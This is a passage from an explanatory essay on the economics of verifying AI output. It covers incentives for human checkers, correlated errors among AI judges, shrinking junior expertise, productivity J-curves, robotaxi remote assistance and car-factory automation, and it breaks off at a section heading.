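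For example, if the AI errs in 1% of cases and each missed error costs $1,000, a firm that pays for accuracy would do better to stop checking, while a firm that plants errors would keep checking. The last column leaves out the cost of preparing the planted errors and the time checkers spend on them. Planting errors doesn't make checking worthwhile when mistakes are both rare and cheap.

A firm can plant errors by altering the AI's output, which is easy but may not produce realistic mistakes. It can also reuse genuine mistakes that people have already corrected, but these are in limited supply. The firm also has to remove the planted errors that checkers miss. In the example, these missed errors amount to 1% of tasks, ten times as many as the AI's own errors if its error rate is 0.1%.

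Yin and colleagues tested their method on survey responses and protein measurements. Combined with a better choice of items for people to check, it cut the budget needed for an equally precise estimate by about 80% for the survey data and 70% for the protein data. But the checkers were simulated and followed the model's assumptions, so these savings don't show how real people would respond.

### How real checkers differ

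Airports have long used planted errors. Many countries require them to add images of weapons to some X-rays of passengers' bags, and under EU rules screeners who find too few must retrain. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 such images from the airport where they worked. They judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for weapons added to loose items in a tray and 8% for those added to bags. Screeners who can recognise the fakes can earn a good score without looking hard for real weapons, though an image that looks odd on close study may still fool a busy screener.

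Planted targets can also improve attention without any bonus. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among Ls, and the T was present in only 10% of ordinary trials. They missed fewer of these Ts when the experimenters mixed in extra trials that contained a T and gave feedback afterwards. But when the students searched for two letters, the benefit for each depended on how often that letter appeared in the extra trials. A reviewer who practises on planted wrong figures may therefore get no better at noticing that an AI agent has ignored an exception in a contract.

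Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work. If 5% of tasks contain planted errors and the AI's own error rate is 0.1%, the checker will see about fifty fake errors for every real one. A checker who responds by redoing every task will use up the time that the AI was supposed to save.

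The evidence that money makes people check more carefully is mixed. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for accuracy made little difference to people rating items without AI help, who were right 68.9% of the time with the bonus and 67.3% without it. Nor did it significantly improve accuracy with AI help or reduce overreliance on the AI. In the experiments behind *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with money at stake asked for AI advice less often, and those who could get advice gave more correct answers. Money probably helps when people could do better by trying harder, but it can't give them expertise they lack. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention also suggests that money can't buy some levels of vigilance.

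Firms could pay for the act of checking instead of the result. In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), rewarding visible checking makes workers less likely to pass on AI output unread, although the effect varies with their ability. But people can fake visible effort, as they did with the plant logs. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes an experiment that paid participants a bonus for solving tasks themselves. They relied on the AI in 10% of the tasks with a bonus, compared with 45% of the others. But some chose to solve a task themselves and then submitted the AI's answer to collect the bonus. Participants also relied less on the AI in tasks where it was better than people. Both problems were smaller when the bonus depended on how much a person could add to the task.

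Professional pride may keep people checking, depending on what they take pride in. Someone who takes pride in checking thoroughly will keep checking however rare errors become. But a checker who hates missing errors has less reason to look as errors become rarer, as does one motivated by money.

Fear of dismissal can keep a checker working hard even when errors are rare. Suppose that every missed error is discovered and the checker is dismissed for it. At an error rate of 0.1%, the checker will keep e at 0.8 if the job is worth $800 more than the alternative. Such a checker misses one error in 5,000 tasks on average, so the job is worth that much if it pays $0.16 a task more than the cost of the effort and the checker can lose it only by missing an error. Total pay is then $0.48 a task. Incentive collapse is therefore a greater danger with occasional pieceworkers, such as people who label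 data for an online platform, than with long-term employees. But the threat works only if the firm can trace errors to the person who missed them, and the firm will sometimes dismiss people who worked as hard as it wanted.

### When careful work becomes too expensive

The same incentive problem can affect people who use AI to do their own work. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model a worker who can be careful or careless. Careful work always succeeds and costs the worker cH in effort. Careless work costs less, cL, and succeeds with probability q. The firm sees only the result and can't impose fines, so to get careful work it must pay at least:

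(cH − cL) / (1 − q)

If being careless means accepting an AI's output unread, q is 1 − p and the wage becomes (cH − cL)/p, which rises as p falls, in the same way as a checker's pay.

Fahn and colleagues focus on another effect of AI, which they assume makes careful work somewhat easier and careless work much easier. This widens the gap between the two effort costs, cH and cL. Suppose a success is worth $50 and careless work succeeds 80% of the time. Before AI, careful work costs the worker $10 in effort and careless work costs $6. AI lowers these costs to $9 and $2. The worker could take another job worth $9 to them after subtracting the cost of effort.

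| | Careful work before AI | Careful work with AI | Careless work with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | $20 | $35 | $11 |
| Average value of output | $50 | $50 | $40 |
| Firm's profit | $30 | $15 | $29 |
| Worker's gain after effort | $10 | $26 | $9 |

With AI, the firm's best option is to stop paying for careful work and offer a simpler, lower-paid job, but both sides end up $1 worse off than before. The firm would prefer to have no AI, but it may be unable to prevent its use. While their pay stays the same, workers have an incentive to use AI without telling the firm, because it makes their work easier.

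Sometimes only the worker loses. If the worker's alternative were worth only $5, the firm could pay $7 for careless work, and its profit would rise to $33 while the worker's gain fell to $5. Fahn and colleagues therefore suggest that governments can help preserve careful jobs by improving workers' alternatives, for instance through unemployment benefits. Their model also predicts that performance pay will become less common for workers with poor alternatives, even in jobs whose tasks haven't changed. Checking this prediction would be a useful test of the model, because its main results depend on the assumption that AI helps careless work more than careful work.

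### Workers who misjudge what the AI can do

Workers can also check less without shirking. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker who wants to complete as many successful projects as possible and decides how long to review the AI's work on each. A worker who overrates the AI cuts review time too far, so a better AI can lead to fewer successful projects.

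Suppose setting up a project takes an hour, and an hour of review would fix about 63% of the AI's failures. Without review, the AI succeeds in 18% of projects, but the worker believes it succeeds in 33%. The worker spends about half an hour reviewing each project and completes 34 successful projects in 100 hours. A better AI succeeds in 29% of projects without review, but the worker believes it succeeds in 50%, stops reviewing, and completes only 29 successful projects in the same time. With accurate beliefs, the worker would have completed 35 with the first AI and 38 with the better one.

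Output eventually rises again if the AI keeps improving. In this model, though, a failed project wastes only time, so the damage would be worse in work where mistakes also harm customers. Workers who underrate the AI still benefit from improvements, but more slowly, because they review too much.

Qi and Wang consider two remedies. The first is to charge workers some or all of the cost of using the AI, so that they take on fewer projects and review each more carefully. Charging the full cost can work when the AI is cheap, but when it is expensive the firm should pay more of the cost, or workers will stop using the AI. The second is to correct workers' beliefs about the AI, which helps most when they overrate it.

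## The view that AI produces more than people can check

Better pay and more accurate beliefs could make checkers more careful, but there may still be too few of them. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that as AI gets cheaper, the scarcest resource becomes the time of people who can tell whether its work is right. They expect firms to use much of that work without checking it. In their core model, they assumed how each cost behaves rather than estimating it from data.

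### Two costs and four kinds of work

The cost to automate a task depends on how complex the task is (H), how much computing power is available (K), and how much the AI can learn from public knowledge (A) and the firm's private records (P):

cost to automate = H / [K × (A + P)]

The cost to verify the result depends on an expert's wage (w), how long a mistake takes to come to light (t), and how much experience the expert has (S):

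cost to verify = w × t / S

Some programming errors show up within milliseconds, while a bad venture capital investment can take years to fail. Catalini and colleagues treat this delay as a cost because whoever approves the work remains responsible for it until the outcome is known. Their cost to verify therefore includes more than the $2 for a review at the support desk, which covers only the reviewer's time. Their measure can also be too pessimistic, because some errors can be found long before they cause harm. A lawyer, for example, may spot a missing clause in minutes, even if the dispute it would cause is years away.

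A firm automates a task when the cost to automate is below the wage. It can afford to check the result when the cost to verify is below its verification budget (B), the most it is willing to pay. The model's two main quantities follow from these tests:

measurability gap = share of tasks that are cheap to automate − share that are affordable to verify

verifiable share = share of tasks that are both cheap to automate and affordable to verify

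The two tests also divide work into four zones.

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Finding a train that arrives before nine |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Choosing investments for a pension |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Cutting hair |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Bringing up a child |

Suppose that of 100 tasks, 35 are in the safe zone, 25 in the runaway zone, 15 in the artisan zone and 25 in the tacit zone. AI is cheap for the 60 tasks in the safe and runaway zones, and people can afford to check the 50 in the safe and artisan zones, so the measurability gap is 10 percentage points. That understates the problem, because all 25 runaway tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. As Catalini and colleagues acknowledge, the artisan tasks offset part of the runaway zone in the calculation.

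If AI became cheap enough for every task and checking stayed the same, the safe zone would grow from 35 tasks to 50 and the runaway zone from 25 to 50. Better AI therefore increases both the work firms can safely automate and the work they can't check. The gap widens because, in the model, computing power can grow without limit and human experience can't keep up.

The model also makes the more questionable assumption that unchecked AI work adds nothing to useful output, although it counts human work in full whether or not anybody checks it. When the support desk's agent made errors in only 0.5% of cases, review no longer paid for itself, so the agent's work would fall in the model's runaway zone and count as worthless. Yet the agent saved $4.75 a case without any review. Work that is too expensive to check can still be valuable if it is usually right and its mistakes cost little.

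### Why firms use work they haven't checked

The danger is greater when someone other than the firm bears the harm from mistakes. In the model, the harm from unchecked work depends on how much work AI does, what share of it goes unchecked, and how far the unchecked work departs from what people wanted. The firm sets its verification budget by weighing the cost of checking against the part of this harm it bears. If it bears almost none, it checks as little as it can.

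Suppose the customer bears $100 of the $150 loss from each missed error at the support desk. The agent still makes errors in 4% of cases, and a good reviewer still catches 80% of them.

| Cost per case | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| To the firm | $3.16 | $2.50 |
| To customers | $0.80 | $4.00 |
| Total | $3.96 | $6.50 |

Cancelling the review saves the firm $0.66 a case but costs customers another $3.20. The unreviewed agent then costs more in total than a person, assuming the person's $6 includes all the harm from their mistakes. But the firm's accounts correctly show a saving of $3.50. If the firm had to pay the full $150, it would keep the review.

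Firms may also check AI's work too little because they don't receive all the benefits of checking. When one firm pays to develop a good method, others can learn from it.

Catalini and colleagues mention the US property company Zillow, whose pricing model systematically overvalued the homes it bought until its home-buying business collapsed in 2021. The case is a good example of mistakes that take a long time to show, but a weaker one of a firm passing harm on to others, because the losses built up on Zillow's own balance sheet.

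### How expertise could shrink

Bainbridge warned that the second generation of operators in an automated plant would never acquire the skills of the first. Catalini and colleagues apply a similar argument to the whole economy and call it the "missing junior loop." Beginners learn by doing routine work, which is often the first work that firms automate. In the simpler version of their model, experience changes each year by:

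M + N − fS

Here M is the routine work that people do themselves, N is deliberate practice, such as work on a simulator, and f is the fraction of experience lost each year. Experience eventually settles at (M + N)/f.

Suppose a tenth of experience disappears each year, nobody practises on simulators, and automation halves the routine work people do. Experience eventually halves, so the cost to verify doubles. But the cost is only about 10% higher after two years and a third higher after seven.

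The formula assumes that people learn nothing from checking AI's work, which seems too strong. A junior lawyer who reviews an AI's drafts with a senior colleague will learn something, although perhaps less than by writing them. Simulated practice can also replace some of the lost experience. Catalini and colleagues see a limit to this, because AI could also do any task that people can simulate perfectly.

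Elsewhere, the paper suggests that experts' wages may rise faster than their experience, so that a more experienced expert costs more per check despite working faster. A loss of experience would then make checking cheaper, which conflicts with the argument. The cost rises as the model predicts only if wages rise more slowly than experience, or if the shortage of experts itself pushes wages up.

Experts may also help to replace themselves, which Catalini and colleagues call the "codifier's curse." When a lawyer corrects a contract drafted by an AI, the firm gets a record of the errors and how to fix them. The firm can train the AI on these records, which makes the lawyer's work cheaper to automate. Refusing to help would achieve little, because another lawyer would probably do it for the pay.

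This widens the measurability gap only if the records help the AI more than they help people check it. The lawyer's corrections could also become a list of tests for later drafts, which would make checking easier. Catalini and colleagues left this feedback out of their core model, so we can't tell from it which effect is larger.

### What has happened to junior hiring

The missing junior loop is the part of the theory with the most labour-market evidence. Catalini and colleagues cite an earlier version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a US payroll company. The latest version's sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. The paper ranks occupations by how much of the work AI could affect and follows employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026.

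Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Firms hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them.

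Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that these figures don't establish that AI caused the decline. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was about 18 percentage points, but it fell to 9 points when they accounted for the share of graduates in each occupation. This adjustment might remove the effect of another cause, such as disrupted education during the pandemic, or part of AI's own effect, since AI is good at much of what formal education teaches. The payroll sample may also exaggerate the national pattern. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in a large government survey, too small to distinguish from zero.

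Timing is another reason for doubt. In *Looking for the Ladder*, a reply to the first version of the research, the Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet found that job advertisements in exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, months before ChatGPT's release and just as the US central bank began raising interest rates. They also point out that a general hiring freeze shrinks the youngest group most. If firms neither hired nor dismissed anyone for a year, about a quarter of the workers aged 22 to 25 would age out of the group and nobody would replace them, while each older group would gain workers from the one below it.

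*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) found similar timing in US unemployment claims. The risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's release. Once the researchers accounted for interest rates, exposure to AI explained almost none of the later change. They also examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles, because unemployment claims miss graduates who never found a first job. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and those gaps also opened before ChatGPT's release. The data on when people started jobs end in December 2024, so the study can't rule out a later effect.

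Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the 18-point gap barely changed when they accounted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, although their measure predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries. The shortfall also grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. AI probably had little to do with the first fall in hiring, but it is a more plausible cause of the shortfall's recent growth.

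Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites studies that found no clear effect on overall employment in Denmark or the United States, but also a British study in which firms highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, especially of junior staff. Fortune (2026) reports that the consultancy PwC found entry-level job advertisements were still increasing worldwide, although the most exposed firms were looking for more senior people.

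Even if AI caused the whole 19% shortfall and it became permanent, the loss of expertise might be modest. Under the model's formula, a 19% fall in routine practice would eventually raise the cost to verify by about 23%. The increase would be larger if the juniors who still find jobs also do less routine work, which payroll data don't measure. No one can yet observe a resulting shortage of experts, because many of the people firms didn't hire after 2022 would not have become senior until the 2030s.

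### When AI checks AI

A firm that can't find or afford enough experts may use a second AI to check the first. In the model, the firm uses whichever checker is cheaper, and AI checkers get cheaper as computing power grows, so more work appears to be checked. But if both AIs tend to make the same mistakes, the second will approve many of the first one's errors. Catalini and colleagues represent this with a "correlation penalty," which they assume is large.

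Other researchers have measured how often AI models share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two answers was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. They summarised how much independent evidence a panel provides with this formula:

effective number of judges = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges.

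With an error rate of 8% and that correlation, a second judge would repeat about 60% of the first judge's errors, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. Suppose the support desk replaces its good reviewer with an AI checker that costs $0.10 a case and shares the agent's errors to a similar extent, and so catches 40% of them. The figures exclude the cost of false alarms.

| Checker | Cost per case |
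|---|---|
| None | $6.50 |
| AI that catches 40% of errors | $4.33 |
| Person who catches 80% of errors | $3.96 |
| AI that catches 92% of errors, as the firm expects | $1.37 |

The AI checker is much better than no checker. But the firm wrongly assumes that the two AIs err independently. It expects to save about $2.60 a case by replacing the reviewer, but loses $0.37.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same problem when one model marks another's answers. The judging models accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves, and gave especially generous marks to models from the same provider. Larger panels don't necessarily help. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A unanimous vote can therefore be wrong much more often than a firm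 would expect.

Using a different kind of AI may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and AI models built to make decisions made some of the same errors. Some of these may not have been true errors, since human raters sometimes disagreed about the right answer.

Mixing stronger and weaker models can make a panel of judges more independent, but this is useful only if the added judges are accurate enough. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% that the three leading models from different companies achieved by themselves.

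Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to measure how often AI checkers share mistakes. A firm should include real mistakes its own agent has made in the set, because the checker might easily catch planted mistakes but miss those it shares with the agent.

### Work that a machine can check reliably

Some automatic checks avoid shared errors because they don't rely on an AI's judgement. A proof checker, for example, is a program that tests whether every step in a mathematical proof follows fixed logical rules. A firm can run the program as often as it needs, so checking can also keep up with production.

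The strongest reply to the claim that human checking must limit how much AI work people can trust is that a shortage of human checkers matters less if machines can do most of the checking. Catalini and colleagues accept that mathematical proofs are easy to verify, because people can establish that a proof is correct without understanding how the AI found it. But their definition of verification makes the limit hard to escape, because they count any check a machine can perform as ordinary automated work and only the checks that still need people as verification.

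Formal checks establish that the work meets a written requirement, but people still have to decide whether the requirement is right. For example, a proof that a payment program never issues the same refund twice doesn't show whether its refund policy is fair. Still, the requirement is often much shorter than the work, so it takes less time to review.

Simple checks can help even where nobody can prove that the whole job is right. The support desk could use an ordinary program to confirm that an order exists, that the customer hasn't already received a refund, and that the refund is no larger than the payment. If these checks cost almost nothing and caught half of the agent's errors, a case would cost $3.66 without a human reviewer, compared with $3.96 with a good reviewer and no program. Adding the reviewer to the program would reduce the cost to $3.39, because people can catch some of the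 errors the program misses.

Other tools can help people find mistakes sooner. Catalini recommends investing in tools that monitor AI's output and bringing people back in when needed, according to MIT Sloan. In his model, halving the time it takes to discover a mistake reduces the cost of verification as much as doubling an expert's experience. It would therefore offset the whole cost increase in the earlier example, in which automation halved the routine work that people learn from.

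Tools will help less when the outcome depends on events far in the future. A program can quickly check whether a pension portfolio has high fees or takes more risk than the customer wanted, but nobody can know how well the portfolio will perform over thirty years, whether an AI or a person chose the investments.

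## The view that early losses are a normal cost of learning

Firms may get better at using and checking AI, as they did with earlier machines. Some economists therefore expect even worthwhile automation to lose money at first. If they are right, a firm that waits until an AI agent is clearly cheaper than its staff may start learning too late.

### Why electricity took decades to improve factories

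The economic historian Paul David made the classic comparison between computers and electricity in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were wondering why computers had done so little for productivity. Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. But according to History News Network, an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making businesses more efficient.

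A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one large engine, through shafts and belts. Owners stacked the machines on several floors around the engine and put each one where a belt could reach it, even if that made the work harder to organise. Many first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and changed nothing else, which saved little. The bigger gains came once each machine had its own motor. Owners could then build factories on one floor, arrange the machines in the order of the work and switch one off without stopping the others.

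A firm that puts an AI agent into an approval process designed for people may be in the same position as a factory owner who replaced only the engine. But the history also gives firms a reason to be patient. Many owners were right to wait, because an old factory that still ran well was often not worth replacing.

### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, developed a general theory of such delays for general purpose technologies, like steam power and computers, which spread widely, keep improving and lead to further inventions. Firms have to redesign their work and train their staff to benefit from these technologies. Official statistics count the labour spent on these changes but mostly leave out their value. Measured productivity therefore dips at first and rises later, roughly in the shape of a J.

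Suppose a company's 100 employees make $10 million of goods a year. To prepare for AI, the company moves ten of them from production to redesigning the work for a year. Output falls to $9 million, so measured productivity falls by 10%. But if the new design is worth $1 million, the company has produced as much value as before. The next year, all 100 employees return to production and make $11.5 million of goods. Measured productivity rises by 28%. This exaggerates the improvement, because the previous year's figure was too low and part of the increase is a return on the $1 million investment.

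Brynjolfsson and colleagues used share prices to estimate the missing investment. When a company's market value rises by more than its recorded investment, they attribute the difference to assets that the accounts leave out. After including the assets related to software and computer hardware, they estimated that US productivity was 15.9% above the official figure at the end of 2017. The effect of AI was still small but growing. The method relies on investors valuing companies correctly, so it would overstate the missing assets during a stock-market bubble.

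Even with better statistics, the company would have $1 million less to sell in the first year, and it would recover that money only if the new design works.

### AI in American factories

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that early losses from AI were real and not just a gap in the statistics. It used US Census Bureau data on about 28,500 factories in 2021 and about 55,000 manufacturing firms between 2012 and 2021. The data predate ChatGPT, and most of the AI was of older kinds, such as machine vision and software that predicts equipment failures. Only 22.8% of factories used any AI in 2021.

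The table shows the estimated effect of using one standard deviation more AI, a common measure of the typical difference between factories or firms. Productivity in the first three rows means output relative to labour, equipment and other inputs combined.

| Comparison | Estimated effect of more AI use |
|---|---|
| Similar factories in 2021 | Productivity 1.33% lower |
| Factories on the margin of adopting AI in 2021 | Productivity 44% lower |
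| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | Productivity about 2% lower |
| Surviving firms from 2017 to 2021 | Sales per worker grew 0.3% more and employment 0.8% more |

The 44% figure needs caution because it comes from comparing factories whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle with factories whose managers did not. The second group used only 0.08 standard deviations more AI but was about 6% less productive per worker. The method attributes the whole productivity gap to that small difference in AI use, which implies a much larger effect for a full standard deviation. If the second group was less productive for any other reason, the estimate is wrong. McElheran and colleagues tested for some other explanations and found no sign of them, but they don't apply the figure to factories in general. It describes about 3% of the factories in the sample.

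As they adjusted, factories held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, which suggests where the losses came from. AI that learns by trial and error can also reduce output for a while, because some of the settings it tries are worse than the old ones.

Older factories had the largest losses. At those more than 25 years old, roughly half of the estimated loss came from abandoning useful management practices, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor workers. Younger businesses had fewer established practices to abandon, and the firm-level estimates imply that those less than about 13 years old became more productive even in the early period.

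The later growth supports the J-curve, but it was modest. If the last two rows of the table are roughly comparable, the average surviving firm recovered less than a fifth of its productivity loss in four years. Firms may have gained in other ways, since factories without AI seemed to benefit when other factories in the same firm used it. McElheran and colleagues could not tell when the gains overtook the losses.

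### Why a firm might start before it pays

Manufacturers have long accepted early losses in the hope of lower costs later. In the 1960s, the Boston Consulting Group promoted the "experience curve," the claim that the cost of a product falls by 20–30% each time total output doubles. McElheran and colleagues mention that Black & Decker, a toolmaker, used it to undercut competitors, expecting costs to fall.

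Staff at a firm that uses an AI agent also learn from experience which cases to give it, where it makes mistakes and how to check its work quickly. Meanwhile, the AI gets cheaper. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year.

Suppose the support desk handles 120,000 cases a year, and each case costs $6 when a person handles it. With an AI agent, each case costs $7 in the first year, while the staff are learning, and $4 after that. These figures include $0.50 for the agent, a price that then falls 13-fold a year. The table shows how much the firm gains or loses compared with keeping people on the work.

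| | Start now | Wait a year, then learn | Wait a year for an agent that needs no learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | −$120,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Year 2 | +$295,000 | −$65,000 | +$295,000 |
| Year 3 | +$300,000 | +$300,000 | +$300,000 |
| Total | +$475,000 | +$235,000 | +$595,000 |

If the firm has to learn for itself, waiting costs it $240,000, because the savings begin a year later. If it can soon buy an agent that needs no learning, waiting gains it $120,000. The case for starting early therefore depends on whether a firm can buy experience. A developer can fix mistakes its agent makes at every firm, but it may know little about one firm's unusual refund rules.

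Fast progress can make that experience more valuable. Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models. Competitors can therefore soon get similar AI cheaply, and a firm that already knows how to use it can expand straight away while others are still learning. But in Tewari's model, fast progress favours waiting when a firm's existing system would benefit little from the improvement.

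Cheaper AI does little to reduce the cost of supervision. At the support desk, a 13-fold fall in the price of AI saves $0.46 a case. The earlier setup with a tired reviewer, which lost $0.80 a case, would still lose $0.34. Cheaper AI helps more if the firm uses it for extra automatic checks that work well.

The price of the AI a particular firm needs may also fall much faster or slower than average. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another. These estimates are for a fixed level of performance, so a firm that keeps upgrading to the best model may not see its bill fall.

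### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis may be an example of supervision getting cheaper. *Robotaxi Economics* (2023), a post on DSHR's Blog, quotes New York Times reporting that Cruise, controlled by General Motors, had 1.5 operations workers per car in 2023. The post roughly estimates that these workers and the car together cost $306 a day, compared with an Uber driver's pay of $144.

Many of those workers had jobs other than helping cars in difficulty. Cruise had about one remote assistant for every 15–20 cars, according to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*, and each car received help for 2–4% of its time on the road. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, which is two to three times as many cars per assistant as at Cruise.

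The comparison is between two companies, so it doesn't establish how much either one learned. Waymo's figure also covers its whole fleet, which may include cars that are parked or charging. Better evidence would be the number of times a Waymo car needs help per mile in each year. In a 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo said that improvements had "materially reduced" requests per mile but did not give the rate. None of the seven companies that Markey asked disclosed how often people help their cars, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

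Remote assistance nevertheless seems to be a small part of Waymo's costs. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo gives more than 400,000 rides a week, so each ride uses less than two minutes of an assistant's time. If an assistant costs $30 an hour, that is less than $1 a ride. The figure leaves out the mechanics, cleaners and other workers who make up most of the operations staff, so it is not comparable with Cruise's 1.5 workers per car.

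Waymo's assistants answer requests from the cars instead of watching them continuously, which avoids the long periods of monitoring that Bainbridge warned about. But a car's software may fail to detect a problem. In October 2023, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her. Fortune (2024) reported that the Cruise car misclassified the crash as a side collision and began to pull over, dragging her beneath it. California withdrew Cruise's permit for driverless cars, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. Assistants also make mistakes. Markey's office describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information.

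Less supervision would not be worthwhile if it led to more crashes, but Waymo's safety record is good. In its own analysis of 271 million driverless miles through June 2026, the company found 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). This implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,030.

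An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo vehicles crashed much less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

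Waymo still had problems to solve in November 2026. California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, according to Fortune. By the end of the month, it had also issued two safety recalls, one of them without a fix yet, Carscoops reported. Shared software lets every car benefit from one lesson, but it can also give them all the same fault.

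Most firms that use AI agents have less opportunity to learn than Waymo, which develops the system it operates and can change the software when its human assistants find a problem. A support desk that rents an agent can change the instructions it gives the agent and the way it checks the work, but it depends on the developer for deeper improvements.

### How to tell learning from a bad investment

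A manager can describe almost any loss as the bottom of a J-curve and promise that the gains are a year away. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that productivity may also disappoint because the technology is less useful than people hoped. A firm can protect itself by deciding in advance what should improve and by when. If the support desk expected its cost per case to fall from $7 to $4 after a year, and the cost is still $6.50 after eighteen months, the firm should doubt that it is learning.

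Learning also depends on people who understand the work, and a firm may already have dismissed them. If the support desk let its experienced staff go at the start and never learned to use the agent better, it would lose about $245,000 over three years instead of gaining $475,000. The practices that older factories abandoned had helped managers learn from shop-floor workers. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had to hire people again after replacing many employees with chatbots. Waymo, by contrast, still employs professional drivers to test its technology.

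The evidence for later gains is also incomplete because it comes mainly from firms that survived. Suppose ten equally large firms adopt AI, four close and the other six each grow by 5%. A study of the survivors would find growth of 5%, although the ten firms together had shrunk by 37%. The right comparison is between all the adopters and similar firms that did not adopt AI, including the firms in both groups that closed. McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of later growth are probably too favourable for this kind of reason. Judging robotaxis by Waymo's current costs would be the same mistake, because it would leave out the money General Motors lost on Cruise.

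The timing of losses could help distinguish the learning view from the others. If firms are learning, costs should be highest at the start and fall with experience, even if the AI stays the same. Early adopters should also do better for a while than later adopters that use the same AI. If fading expertise is the bigger problem, savings should come first and losses later, as skilled staff leave or get out of practice. So-so automation would keep producing small savings however long a firm used it. If Catalini and colleagues are right, the share of work that nobody can afford to check should grow as AI improves.

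If a firm is learning, its reviewers should spend less time on each case without missing more errors. A fall in review time alone would not show learning, because careless reviewers are also quick.

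## Did factories automate too soon? General Motors, Tesla and Ford

Car makers have been automating for decades, so the results of some of their largest bets are known. General Motors (GM) filled new plants with robots in the 1980s. Tesla tried to automate the final assembly of its Model 3 in 2017 and 2018. Ford came to rely on automated quality systems, was disappointed by them, and then spent three years bringing in experienced engineers.

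| | What the firm automated | What went wrong | What it cost | What the firm did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM, 1980s | Much of the work in new plants, including moving the cars | One new plant was at half capacity after a year | $500 million for that plant | Removed some machines and involved workers in improving quality |
| Tesla, 2017–18 | Much of final assembly | It made about 2,000 cars a week instead of 5,000 | About $4,000 extra per car of yearly capacity, on analysts' estimate | Scrapped a network of conveyors and added an assembly line |
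| Ford, early 2020s | Some quality checks | Defects still reached customers | Unknown | Brought in 350 experienced engineers and kept the AI |

### Hamtramck's first year

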